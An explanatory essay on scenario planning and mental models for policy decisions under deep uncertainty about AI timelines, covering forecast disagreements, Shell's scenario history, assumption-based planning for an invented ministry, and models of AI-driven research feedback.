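# Scenario planning and mental models for decisions under deep uncertainty about AI timelines

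## Why AI timelines call for more than a forecast

Scenario planning is a family of methods for making decisions that depend on something nobody can reliably forecast. People who use it write several scenarios of how the future could unfold, test their options against each, and look for actions that work in more than one. Military analysts developed it in the 1950s, large companies adopted it in the 1970s, and researchers and governments have recently applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). Nobody knows when, or whether, AI will transform the economy and society, but governments, AI laboratories, funders and firms have to commit money and people now, and some of their options take years to have any effect.

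Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level. Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, as AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Authors set different thresholds for both terms, so a forecast date means little without the threshold it refers to.

A timeline is an estimate of when AI will cross a stated threshold, and it is best expressed as a probability distribution. In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay published by Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord discusses Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for early dates. Kokotajlo's distribution for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some year after 2050.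 Most people who hear "2030" from him would picture something like 2029 to 2031, a far narrower range than his.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a date or a probability that someone can check. A scenario is an internally consistent account of one way the future could unfold. Its writers use it to test decisions and need not think it likely. A plan is a set of actions that someone has committed to, with a date or a condition for each. People often confuse the three. Ord complains that many media outlets reported the scenario *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction.

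### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, a distinction the field still uses. An insurer with records of many thousands of houses faces risk. If one house in a thousand burns down each year and a house costs $300,000 to rebuild, the expected loss is $300 per house each year, and the insurer can set a premium from that. A founder with a product unlike any before it faces uncertainty, because there are no similar cases from which to compute a frequency. AI forecasters face uncertainty too. They normally start from a base rate, but Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, points out that there are no past transitions to transformative AI from which to calculate how often humanity comes through one.

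Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organisation, widened the idea in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They call uncertainty deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the causal model, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. Ignorance or disagreement about any one of these can be enough. AI timelines involve all three, though not to the same degree.

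The plainest disagreement is about the causal model. In an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, 52.4% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods suffice and 26.2% thought they might, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The sample is small and the shares are rough, but the researchers disagree about the mechanism, and more data on the current trend will not settle that by itself.

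Even an explicit forecasting model can fail quickly. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, used three methods to estimate when AI would replace human programmers at a leading company. The dates nearly coincided, which made the group somewhat more confident, but all three methods fed the same underlying model, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. Less than three months later METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their model's distributions had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. They looked for the fault in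 the model and reached no firm conclusion. The size of the miss is also uncertain, because METR would not be surprised by a true rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

Convergence Analysis describes a tournament in which superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, debated AI risk with domain experts for months, but the two groups' views did not converge. Ord draws a milder conclusion from such disputes than Lempert and his colleagues might. He thinks everyone should adopt a broad distribution, and his own for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. On this view, planners face an ordinary decision under uncertainty with a very wide probability distribution. The practical difference is small because an interval that wide excludes hardly any future a planner would care about, and the distribution's exact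 shape depends on which experts one trusts.

Language models drafted the RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and its human authors checked it. In it, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that trends in computing power and investment still have real predictive value for near-term action.

People who agree on AI timelines can still disagree about what to do because their values differ. Sarma and colleagues observe that a government official and a venture capitalist may accept the same forecast and still weigh security against innovation differently. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to overtake the best human researchers in 2027 and call for a pause. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years and, as reported in The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), argues against writing rules before people understand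 the technology better. They disagree partly about what rules would achieve and partly about how much delay to accept for the sake of safety, and no forecast will resolve the second disagreement.

### Three events that share one date

Much confusion comes from dating three events as one. Sarma and colleagues separate them:

- **Capability:** a system with the ability in question exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
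- **Deployment:** firms and the public use that ability in everyday products and workflows.
- **Transformation:** productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics begin to change measurably and on a large scale.

Computer scientists usually forecast when AI will be able to do certain things, while economists usually forecast when it will transform the economy. So a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

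The gaps between these events could be long or short. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. The two figures do not really conflict, since the number of users measures early deployment and the factory figure measures the reorganisation that came long after it. Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable AI might help to deploy itself, which is a reason to doubt that the historical gap applies to AI.

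Over the past eighteen months, AI capabilities seem to have advanced much faster than their economic effects. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews forecasts by Todd and others. In August 2025, he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September. Capability ran years ahead of his forecast, but he was largely right about the economy. Like most forecasters, he had expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. A planner who used a single date for both capability and economic effects would have been badly wrong about one of them.

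Which event matters depends on the decision. A security agency has to watch AI capabilities, because a dangerous one can do harm before anyone deploys it widely. A labour ministry has more time and can watch the economy instead. When RAND ran exercises on AGI policy in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had.

### The spread of forecasts in late 2026

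Current estimates come from very different groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers of a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The AI Futures Project builds models of AI research and then adjusts their output by judgement. Metaculus, a public platform, pools its users' forecasts. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys authors at the leading AI conferences. Its latest results were published in September 2026 but were collected in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Leaders of AI laboratories give dates in interviews, as Hassabis did in October, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

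| Forecasters | Date of the estimate | Threshold | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Commercial AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of such tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 (an 80% chance) |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
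| Metaculus users, in Sarma and colleagues | Early 2026 | The platform's own AGI criteria | Median about 2033 |
| AI Impacts survey, in Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey, in Portfolio | December 2024 | Every occupation is automatable | 50% by 2098 |
| Hassabis, in Tom's Guide | October 2026 | Human-level cognition across the full range of abilities | 2028 or 2029 |

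Two of these rows rest on assumptions that make their dates earlier. The panel's 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. The chance of that is about 80%, and the chance of arrival by 2050 if it happens is 50%, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Under the same assumption, the panel puts 75% on arrival by 2065, which is about 60% overall, so the overall chance passes 50% around 2057. These figures are rough because they multiply the medians of different answers. The AI Futures estimate leaves out the possibility that governments or companies choose to slow down.

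Each sample is biased in its own way. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed responses from 1,580 people. Researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented, and the answers predate nearly two years of fast progress. Metaculus draws people who are unusually interested in AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Metaculus's definition of AGI is too strict because it includes robotics, and too lax because it leaves out long independent projects and new scientific insight.

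Changing the threshold in the latest round of the AI Impacts survey moves the forecast date by 56 years, and some of that gap probably reflects the wording of the questions rather than any real difference. In the previous round, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Katja Grace and colleagues found an even wider gap, between 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the automation of every occupation. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than a person could presumably also do every job, so the two dates should be close together. According to Portfolio, the researchers behind the latest round do not know why they are so far apart.

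Forecasters still disagree widely once the wording is fixed. The AI Futures threshold demands at least as much skill as the panel's, since it requires AI to beat top experts rather than the 90th percentile. Yet Lifland and colleagues put the chance of crossing it before 2028 at 35–65%, while the panel's figures imply only about 20% by 2039. The panel's cost limit, the condition about slowdowns and the half-year between the two estimates could explain some of that gap, but hardly most of it. On identical questions, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, traced roughly half of the variation in expert forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between experts. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against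 39% of American adults. The staff know the technology better and also have a stake in it, and the comparison cannot separate the two. No one has a defensible single figure for how much of the disagreement definitions explain, but they can shift a date by decades, and forecasts can still differ by decades when the definition is the same.

Forecasters also change their dates. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) shows that several AI Futures researchers pushed theirs back during 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland then pulled theirs forward in 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the replacement of human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 in one quarter. Hassabis spoke of five to ten years in December 2025 and of two to three in October 2026, though press accounts of his earlier figures differ.

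Suppose a government is considering a programme that will take effect in January 2033. In Ord's account, Kokotajlo's distribution puts 63% of the probability before the end of the next presidential term that same month, so the programme would probably come too late. On the expert panel's figures, the chance of that is less than 20%. The government cannot wait for the forecasters to agree, and averaging their forecasts would hide the fact that the programme is a good idea if the later forecast is right but wasted if the earlier one is. A probability of arrival also doesn't show whether the programme would change anything, which is what the government most needs to know. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask how to prepare for a range of AI futures, and to treat forecasts as material for scenarios.

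### From RAND to AI policy

Herman Kahn began writing scenarios for the American military at RAND in the 1950s. He described possible futures, including nuclear war, in stories written as if by people living in them. In 1961 he founded the Hudson Institute and extended the method to social questions and public policy. Gaston Berger was developing a similar approach in France at the same time, but he described desirable futures, to guide policy.

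Companies adopted scenarios because their long-range plans usually rested on one "official future", mostly an extended trend line, and the 1973 oil shock proved many of those projections wrong. Pierre Wack had started scenario work at Royal Dutch Shell in 1971, and other companies copied Shell's approach. By 1983, 68% of the large organisations in one survey used alternative scenarios. The technique also gained a reputation for being difficult and expensive, and many firms later dropped it.

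Early scenario planning for AI varied a single factor. Convergence Analysis describes how the economist Anton Korinek varied the date of AGI to get three scenarios: business as usual, AGI in about twenty years, and AGI in about five. Anthropic varied the difficulty of making AI safe. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, studying European competition law, chose factors that allow 486 combinations, too many to examine one at a time, so they examined each factor separately. Kyle Kilian and colleagues started with more than 15 million combinations and used expert forecasts and a computer to reduce them to four. The UK government has also published a set of scenarios, and *AI 2027* follows one detailed story until it branches into two endings, a race and a slowdown.

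### The steps of a scenario exercise

Practitioners differ over the order and the names, but an exercise on AI timelines usually comes down to these steps:

1. **Frame the decision.** Write down who must choose, between which options, by what date, and how long each option takes to have an effect (its lead time).
2. **Expose the mental model.** Get the decision-maker to state the simplified causal picture, often unspoken, behind the current preference.
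3. **Map the causes.** Set out what drives AI capability, its use and its social effects, and how each feeds back on the others.
4. **Pick the critical uncertainties.** Keep the factors that matter greatly to this decision and whose outcome is very uncertain.
5. **Build a small set of scenarios.** Combine those factors into a few futures that differ in ways the decision-maker would feel.
6. **Write them out and play them through.** Give each scenario dates and events, and have people act the main parts.
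7. **Test the options.** Work out how each option does in each scenario and how far it falls short of the best available there (its regret), then look for robust actions, which do acceptably well across many.
8. **Divide the effort.** Decide how much to spend on early arrival and how much on late.
9. **Set signposts and triggers.** Choose observable signs of which way events are going, and fix in advance the value at which an action or a review begins.
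10. **Revise.** Return to the scenarios when a trigger fires or an assumption fails, and change the plan.

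## Framing the decision and finding the assumptions behind it

A usable starting question for a scenario exercise specifies the decision-maker, the options, the deadline, the lead times, how long the choice will be binding, and what kind of AI would make it turn out right or wrong. "When will AGI arrive?" is a poor starting question because nobody can work out what to do from any answer to it.

Ramírez, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *A Faster Way to Build Future Scenarios*, recommend building scenarios for the particular people who will use them rather than for an organisation or a topic in general. One of their two cases is Fazer, a Finnish food company, which began by asking what it would do if its margins or sales volumes dropped sharply. Those questions about the company's own results did little to stretch anyone's thinking. The planners got further once they asked what might happen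 to Fazer's main markets and raw materials. The other case is Unum, the British arm of an American insurer. Its board wanted a draft of the 2030 strategy in May 2025, so the strategy team needed scenarios by mid-March.

### A ministry with 100 units to spend

Take an invented ministry with 100 units of budget for 2027–2036, to test advanced AI and respond to incidents. In December 2026 the minister has to choose between three options:

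- **Fast:** hire a team at market rates. It is ready in January 2028, but it has spent most of the money by the end of 2030, and by then its tests no longer fit the newest systems.
- **Slow:** found a permanent institution with its own laboratory and training. It matures in January 2033 and keeps its methods up to date from then on.
- **Staged:** spend 30 units on a small team now and 40 on beginning the institution, and hold 30 in reserve.

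The minister could close the Fast team at the end of any year. Slow is much harder to reverse, because the money goes into buildings and permanent posts years before anyone knows whether the institution will be ready in time.

The ministry should care about the first AI that could, with little human help, cause an incident too large for the agencies of 2026 to contain. In this example, "advanced AI" means any AI with that capability, regardless of its deployment or economic effect. AGI is the wrong threshold for this decision because a system that can't do most jobs might still help someone cause great damage, while another might do most office work without causing an incident.

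Once the threshold and the lead times are fixed, the ministry can see which differences between forecasts matter to it.

| Advanced AI arrives | Fast | Slow | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Team not ready | Institution not ready | Team not ready, reserve available |
| 2028–2030 | Team ready | Institution not ready | Small team ready, reserve available |
| 2031–2032 | Team out of date | Institution not ready | Small team out of date unless the reserve has renewed it |
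| 2033–2036 | Team out of date, money mostly gone | Institution mature | Smaller institution mature |
| After 2036 | Money gone | Institution needs a new budget | Smaller institution needs a new budget |

Forecasters' disagreement over 2030 or 2034 affects which option the minister should buy, but disagreement over 2040 or 2060 doesn't, since both dates fall in the last row. The minister therefore has to decide how to divide the 100 units when advanced AI could arrive before the institution is ready, soon after, or not within the budget period.

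Royal Dutch/Shell reasoned in much the same way before the 1973 oil shock. Wack (1985) recalls in *Scenarios* that his team thought a disruption of the oil supply was inevitable but could not date it. They added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too soon. They based these delays on Shell's investments rather than on a forecast. A new oil facility typically took 5 years to bring into service and 15 to write off. For the ministry, the corresponding periods are one year, six years and ten.

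### Mental models

Suppose the minister already leans towards Slow. The preference rests on the minister's mental model of what leads to what.

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the mind carries a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions, and uses it to try out alternatives before events force a choice. *Modeling learner-controlled mental model learning processes by a second-order adaptive network model* quotes the passage. Such a model need not look like what it represents. Craik's example, according to *Reasoning about possibilities*, was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of cranks and geared shafts. Craik thought that reasoning itself depended on verbal rules. More than 25 years later, Philip Johnson-Laird and others developed a separate theory in which people also reason with models, and a model's structure matches the situation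 as far as possible.

The later theory helps explain why planners overlook their own assumptions. *Illusory inferences in conditional expressions* explains that people tend to represent the possibilities allowed by what they have accepted and leave out those it excludes, which spares working memory. A conclusion follows necessarily if it holds in every model of the premises, and according to *Causal reasoning with mental models*, a single counterexample refutes it. A minister who has only pictured advanced AI arriving in the mid-2030s has no counterexample in mind and will consider it settled that six years is soon enough. Applying the theory to planning in this way is an extrapolation, since much of it concerns short reasoning problems rather than ten-year budgets.

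Jay Forrester, the engineer who founded system dynamics (the computer modelling of feedback in companies and cities), brought the idea of mental models into policy. In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, he argued that everyone already uses models to make decisions, so the only choice is between better and worse ones. *Mental Models Concepts* quotes his description of mental models as fuzzy, incomplete and liable to change within a single conversation. A planner therefore has to put a mental model on paper to examine it. Forrester wanted to replace mental models with computer models, which he thought could take in far more.

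### What Wack wanted scenarios to do

Wack's first scenarios at Shell combined obvious uncertainties. For France, his team paired large or small supplies of natural gas with a liberalised or unchanged oil market and got four futures, none of which helped anyone make a decision. A wider set of scenarios for top management in London did not help either.

In September 1972 the team tried again, with main scenarios in which the oil-producing countries limited output and prices rose steeply. For managers who expected business as usual, the team added a scenario setting out what would have to happen for them to be right, which Wack called the "three-miracles" scenario. First, Shell would have to find enough new oil in every producing region at once. Its explorers put the chance at 30% in each region separately, but thought success in all of them very unlikely. With only three regions and independent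 chances, the probability would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3%. Second, producers would have to run down their reserves in exchange for money they could not usefully spend. Third, no war or accident could interrupt supply, because there would be no spare capacity.

Shell's top management was impressed and adopted scenario planning, but over the following months no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres acted on what they had heard. Wack concluded that managers choose only among the options their mental model contains, and that scenarios which left the model alone would be "like water on a stone". He stopped trying to produce a good document about the future and set out to change managers' mental models. The scenarios had to connect with what already worried managers, and managers had to rebuild their models themselves. He also kept a surprise-free scenario in the set,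 even though such a future rarely happens, because managers who find nothing familiar are likely to reject the whole set.

Shell's experience is weaker evidence for this than its fame suggests. Wack was judging his own work, and he concedes that the oil embargo of October 1973 persuaded any managers whom the scenarios had not, so nobody can separate the effect of the scenarios from that of the embargo. In *Revisiting and extending our understanding of Pierre Wack's the gentle art*, Burt (2010) found little empirical research on Wack's contribution 25 years after its publication. Experimenters have since tested whether such exercises change mental models. In *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) report that Shell's later scenarios were perhaps less farsighted but had a far deeper impact, because senior leaders were more involved in them.

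Leaders can also reject scenarios that challenge their assumptions. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a planning team wrote three scenarios that took commercial spaceflight seriously. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006, they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, which preserved the centre's traditional assumptions. One of the rejected ideas, that the centre could link NASA with companies and foreign partners, nevertheless caught on and led to new alliances. The study's lead author had spent more than three decades at NASA, which gave him unusual access and perhaps also a reason to see the scenarios as influential.

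### Writing down the unspoken future

Ramírez and colleagues use the term "ghost scenario" for the future that an organisation's current plans assume. It is what older writers call the official future, except that often nobody has stated it. Ramírez and colleagues write it down, choose a few of its assumptions, and build new scenarios that contradict them.

Fazer's planners interviewed senior managers, listed 15 assumptions that all the managers agreed the business held, and narrowed the list to three or four with the management team. Unum's planners worked from strategy papers, board minutes and a survey of executives. They found that the executives mostly expected current trends to continue, with moderate disruption of employment by AI. At a workshop, the planners handed out cards stating the opposite of each assumption, and groups mapped a chain of events that could plausibly lead there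 by 2040. The final scenarios tested two assumptions, one about whether AI would mainly destroy jobs or create skilled ones and the other about how far the government would intervene. Unum sells its insurance through employers, so the point that matters to it is when AI changes employment, which is probably well after the point that matters to the ministry.

To find the assumptions in a document, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, advise planners to look for choices and ask what would have to be true of the world for each to be the right one. An army's decision to stress attack over defence depends on a view of its future wars, but a decision to train excellent soldiers does not, because no army would choose the opposite. When they tried the method on a list of everything the US Army would buy if money were no object, they found only very general assumptions,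 because nobody had yet had to give anything up. The ministry's limit of 100 units is therefore useful in itself, because the minister can't have everything and has to reveal the reasons for preferring Slow.

The interviewer can then draw those reasons as a causal diagram. Each factor that can rise or fall gets a label, and an arrow runs from cause to effect, with a plus sign if the two move in the same direction and a minus sign if they move in opposite ones. Long delays go on the arrows too. The minister's picture might look like this:

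computing power → (+) AI capability → (+) small incidents → (+) public concern → (+) money and powers for the institution → (−) large incidents

Once the diagram is on paper, the minister can correct it and others can challenge it. "Slow is safe" holds only if small incidents come before large ones and the institution grows quickly enough in between. The diagram also has no arrow from AI capability back to AI research, although some competing causal models of AI progress depend on one.

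In the ministry's ghost scenario, AI improves steadily through the 2020s, and developers let the ministry test their systems before release. Around 2030 a few small incidents persuade parliament that the work matters. The institution hires the specialists it needs at civil-service pay and is complete in January 2033, a year or two before advanced AI arrives. Nobody in the ministry has claimed all this, but Slow is a sensible choice only if most of it is true.

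### Assumption-based planning

James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army to find weak points in existing plans. They define an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies the plan. An assumption is important if its failure would require significant changes to the plan, and vulnerable if some plausible event could make it fail within the planning period. Dewar later called important assumptions "load-bearing" in his 2002 book, *Assumption-Based Planning*.

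An assumption passes the importance test, and counts as load-bearing, only if the plan depends on it. The army expected to fight alongside allies and had spent a great deal preparing to do so, but that assumption was not load-bearing because its plans would have worked without them. The assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective was load-bearing, because the whole concept was at risk if they were not.

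Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions in a draft of the army's doctrine, eight of them unstated. To find which assumptions were vulnerable, they asked 16 experts to imagine waking after thirty years asleep. Each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before saying what the army should now look like. Because the experts didn't know what had happened while they slept, they couldn't just extrapolate from recent events, and their questions showed which changes they thought possible and relevant. The planners then worked out four of the resulting failures in detail. The ministry could run the same exercise with officials who "wake" in January 2037.

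Planners can respond to a weak assumption in two ways. A shaping action is an attempt to keep the assumption true, and a hedging action is preparation for its failure. Someone who has to drive to an important dinner in an unreliable car can have it repaired (shaping) or arrange to borrow a neighbour's (hedging). Applied to Slow, the method gives a table like this:

| Assumption | Load-bearing? | Vulnerable by 2036? | Shaping action | Hedging action |
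|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI arrives after January 2033 | Yes | Yes | Press for an international agreement to slow development | Start a small team now |
| Small incidents give at least a year's warning | Yes | Yes | Make developers report near misses | Hold a reserve that the ministry can spend within weeks |
| Developers allow tests before release | Yes | Yes | Make access a legal duty | Learn to test released systems from outside |
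| The institution can hire at civil-service pay | Yes | Yes | Win an exemption from the pay scale | Agree loans of staff with universities |
| Parliament keeps the budget at 100 units | Yes | No, a law fixes it for ten years | None | None |
| Tests designed in 2027 still work in 2033 | No, the institution will design new ones | Yes | None | None |

The assumption about the arrival date is weak even by the expert panel's figures, which imply that AGI before 2033 is unlikely but possible. The ministry's threshold is also probably easier to reach than AGI.

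The ministry can't do everything in the last two columns at once. Dewar and colleagues decide what to start now by asking how soon an assumption could fail, how much warning there would be and how long the action takes to work. Advanced AI could arrive in 2027, perhaps with a few months' warning, and building a team takes a year, so the ministry can't wait for the warning. Hiring for the institution is less urgent, because the first recruitment round will show whether the pay is too low and the full staff isn't needed until 2033. Staged is roughly Slow with the most urgent hedges (a small team and a reserve) added, funded by making the institution smaller.

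A hedge can also undermine a shaping action. Dewar and colleagues compare this to facing a wild animal, where backing away to get a head start may provoke the attack that standing firm was meant to prevent. If the ministry becomes good at testing released systems from outside, developers may argue that it no longer needs access before release.

Dewar admits that the surprises the method has prevented are hard to count, and his evidence is a handful of cases. In one, from late 2000, his team noticed that a manufacturer's plans seemed to depend on an economic boom that would never end. The head of planning was taken aback and agreed to study a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished, leaving it less surprised than it would have been but not entirely prepared.

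A more serious problem for AI is that assumptions can fail together. Four weak assumptions can fail in 15 (2⁴ − 1) combinations. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to consider each assumption separately and add a combination only if it clearly needs special treatment. The ministry has one such combination, an early arrival with a short warning. If AI progresses fast enough to pass the threshold before 2033, the interval between the first small incident and the first large one will probably shrink too. If only the early arrival happens, the ministry still has time to enlarge the team after the first small incident. If only the warning is short, it does little harm provided the institution is already mature. If both happen, the ministry has only its existing team and whatever the reserve can buy within weeks.

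## Causal models of how an AI transition could unfold

People who expect a fast transition think the most important causal link runs from AI capability back to AI research, because AI that speeds up AI research produces better AI sooner. Others accept that capability may rise quickly but expect firms and public bodies to take decades to reorganise around it. Still others expect current methods to stall short of human ability, perhaps until someone finds better ones.

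Research feedback and the plateau are competing accounts of how fast AI capability will grow. Slow diffusion describes what happens after a capability exists, so a planner can combine it with either.

### Research feedback

In this feedback loop, researchers make AI software more efficient, so the same chips do more useful work. Their company uses part of the gain to run more or better AI systems that do research, and these look for further improvements. If research speeds up faster than improvements become harder to find, each round takes less time than the last.

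Write A for the efficiency of the software and E for research effort. Then

growth rate of A = k × E^λ × A^(−β)

where k is a constant. λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps, and is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β (beta) measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, E rises in proportion to A, since software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β exceeds 1.

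With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so the next doubling takes about 93% as long. With λ = 0.4 and the same β, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 107% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold gain) take 3.7 years at r = 1.2 and 7 years at r = 0.8. The first three doublings differ by less than three months in total, so an observer could hardly tell the two cases apart early on. A much higher r would be obvious sooner, since with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2 and all ten doublings take about 20 months.

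If r is above 1, the equation makes A infinite after a finite time. Real software would reach some limit first, so the equation is a guide only to the early part of the process.

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives a plain version of the test, which is whether algorithms at least double in quality when research effort doubles and the number of chips stays the same. While A grows steadily, r equals A's growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort, so researchers can estimate r from past progress. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their estimates put a lot of probability on r being above 1, but the ranges also include values below 1, and they warn that their measures of research inputs and outputs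 are very imperfect.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use an r of 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They also list other estimates of algorithmic progress, from 2.5 times a year (for one stage of training, at the largest scale) to ten times a year (for the whole process). If research effort still triples, those estimates give an r from 0.8 to 2.1. Work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson at Forethought, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, suggests that progress in AI software would not accelerate just by building on its own past ideas, and that it would also need the extra research effort from AI.

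### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

People often call this process recursive self-improvement, but the term has several meanings. In a research note for METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill observe that some people use it for any feedback from AI to its own improvement, while others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth or for fully autonomous research. Their paper is instead about self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds human researchers, chips or other outside inputs. Cunningham and colleagues show that full automation would not guarantee this, because ideas might become harder to find or some other input might run short. Their result contradicts the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

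The simple equation assumes that research effort rises in step with software efficiency. They replace that assumption with measurements and calculate the strength of the loop as a product of three numbers:

- **The return to research**, which is r, taken as 1.
- **The gain in research effort from each extra point of AI capability** on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.
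- **The gain in capability from better software**, about 6.5 points whenever efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7 (one unit on a natural-logarithm scale).

The loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1, so each extra point of capability must raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15% more productive.

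The best available estimate of the loop's strength is lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point, which puts the strength of the loop at 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration, although the effect of each extra point is probably growing.

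That conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Changing one assumption at a time in their formula gives these results:

| Assumption | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| Original values | 0.56 |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 1.13 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 1.18 |
| Engineers' work makes up only a third of research effort | 0.19 |

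The one-third share of research effort in the last row comes from a 2024 estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. It's probably the most important correction, because speeding up engineers doesn't speed up experiments. The fourfold figure is also likely to be too high. Sarma and colleagues recount a 2025 randomised trial by METR in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The trial is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed, even though today's AI is far better than the tools it tested.

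Some newer evidence doesn't rely on those estimates. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. A company presumably shifts computing power that fast only if it finds the work valuable. Even so, Sarma and colleagues point out that greater automation may be needed just to keep progress at its current pace.

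A loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress considerably. If the outside inputs keep growing steadily, a loop of strength 0.56 eventually makes progress 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times as fast as it would be without feedback. METR's later estimate that Anthropic was progressing at twice its historical rate is therefore compatible with a loop strength well below 1. Even a doubling would cause trouble for the ministry, because the advanced AI that the minister expects around 2034 would arrive around 2030, three years before the institution is ready.

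The AI Futures Project is the best-known group that plans around research feedback, and its *AI 2027* is the most detailed public account of the process. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described the same loop, in which AI that is good at coding and research produces the next generation of AI. People differ widely in how strongly they believe in the loop. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of an AI system able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In a 2025 METR study, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters 8%, that growth in effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029.

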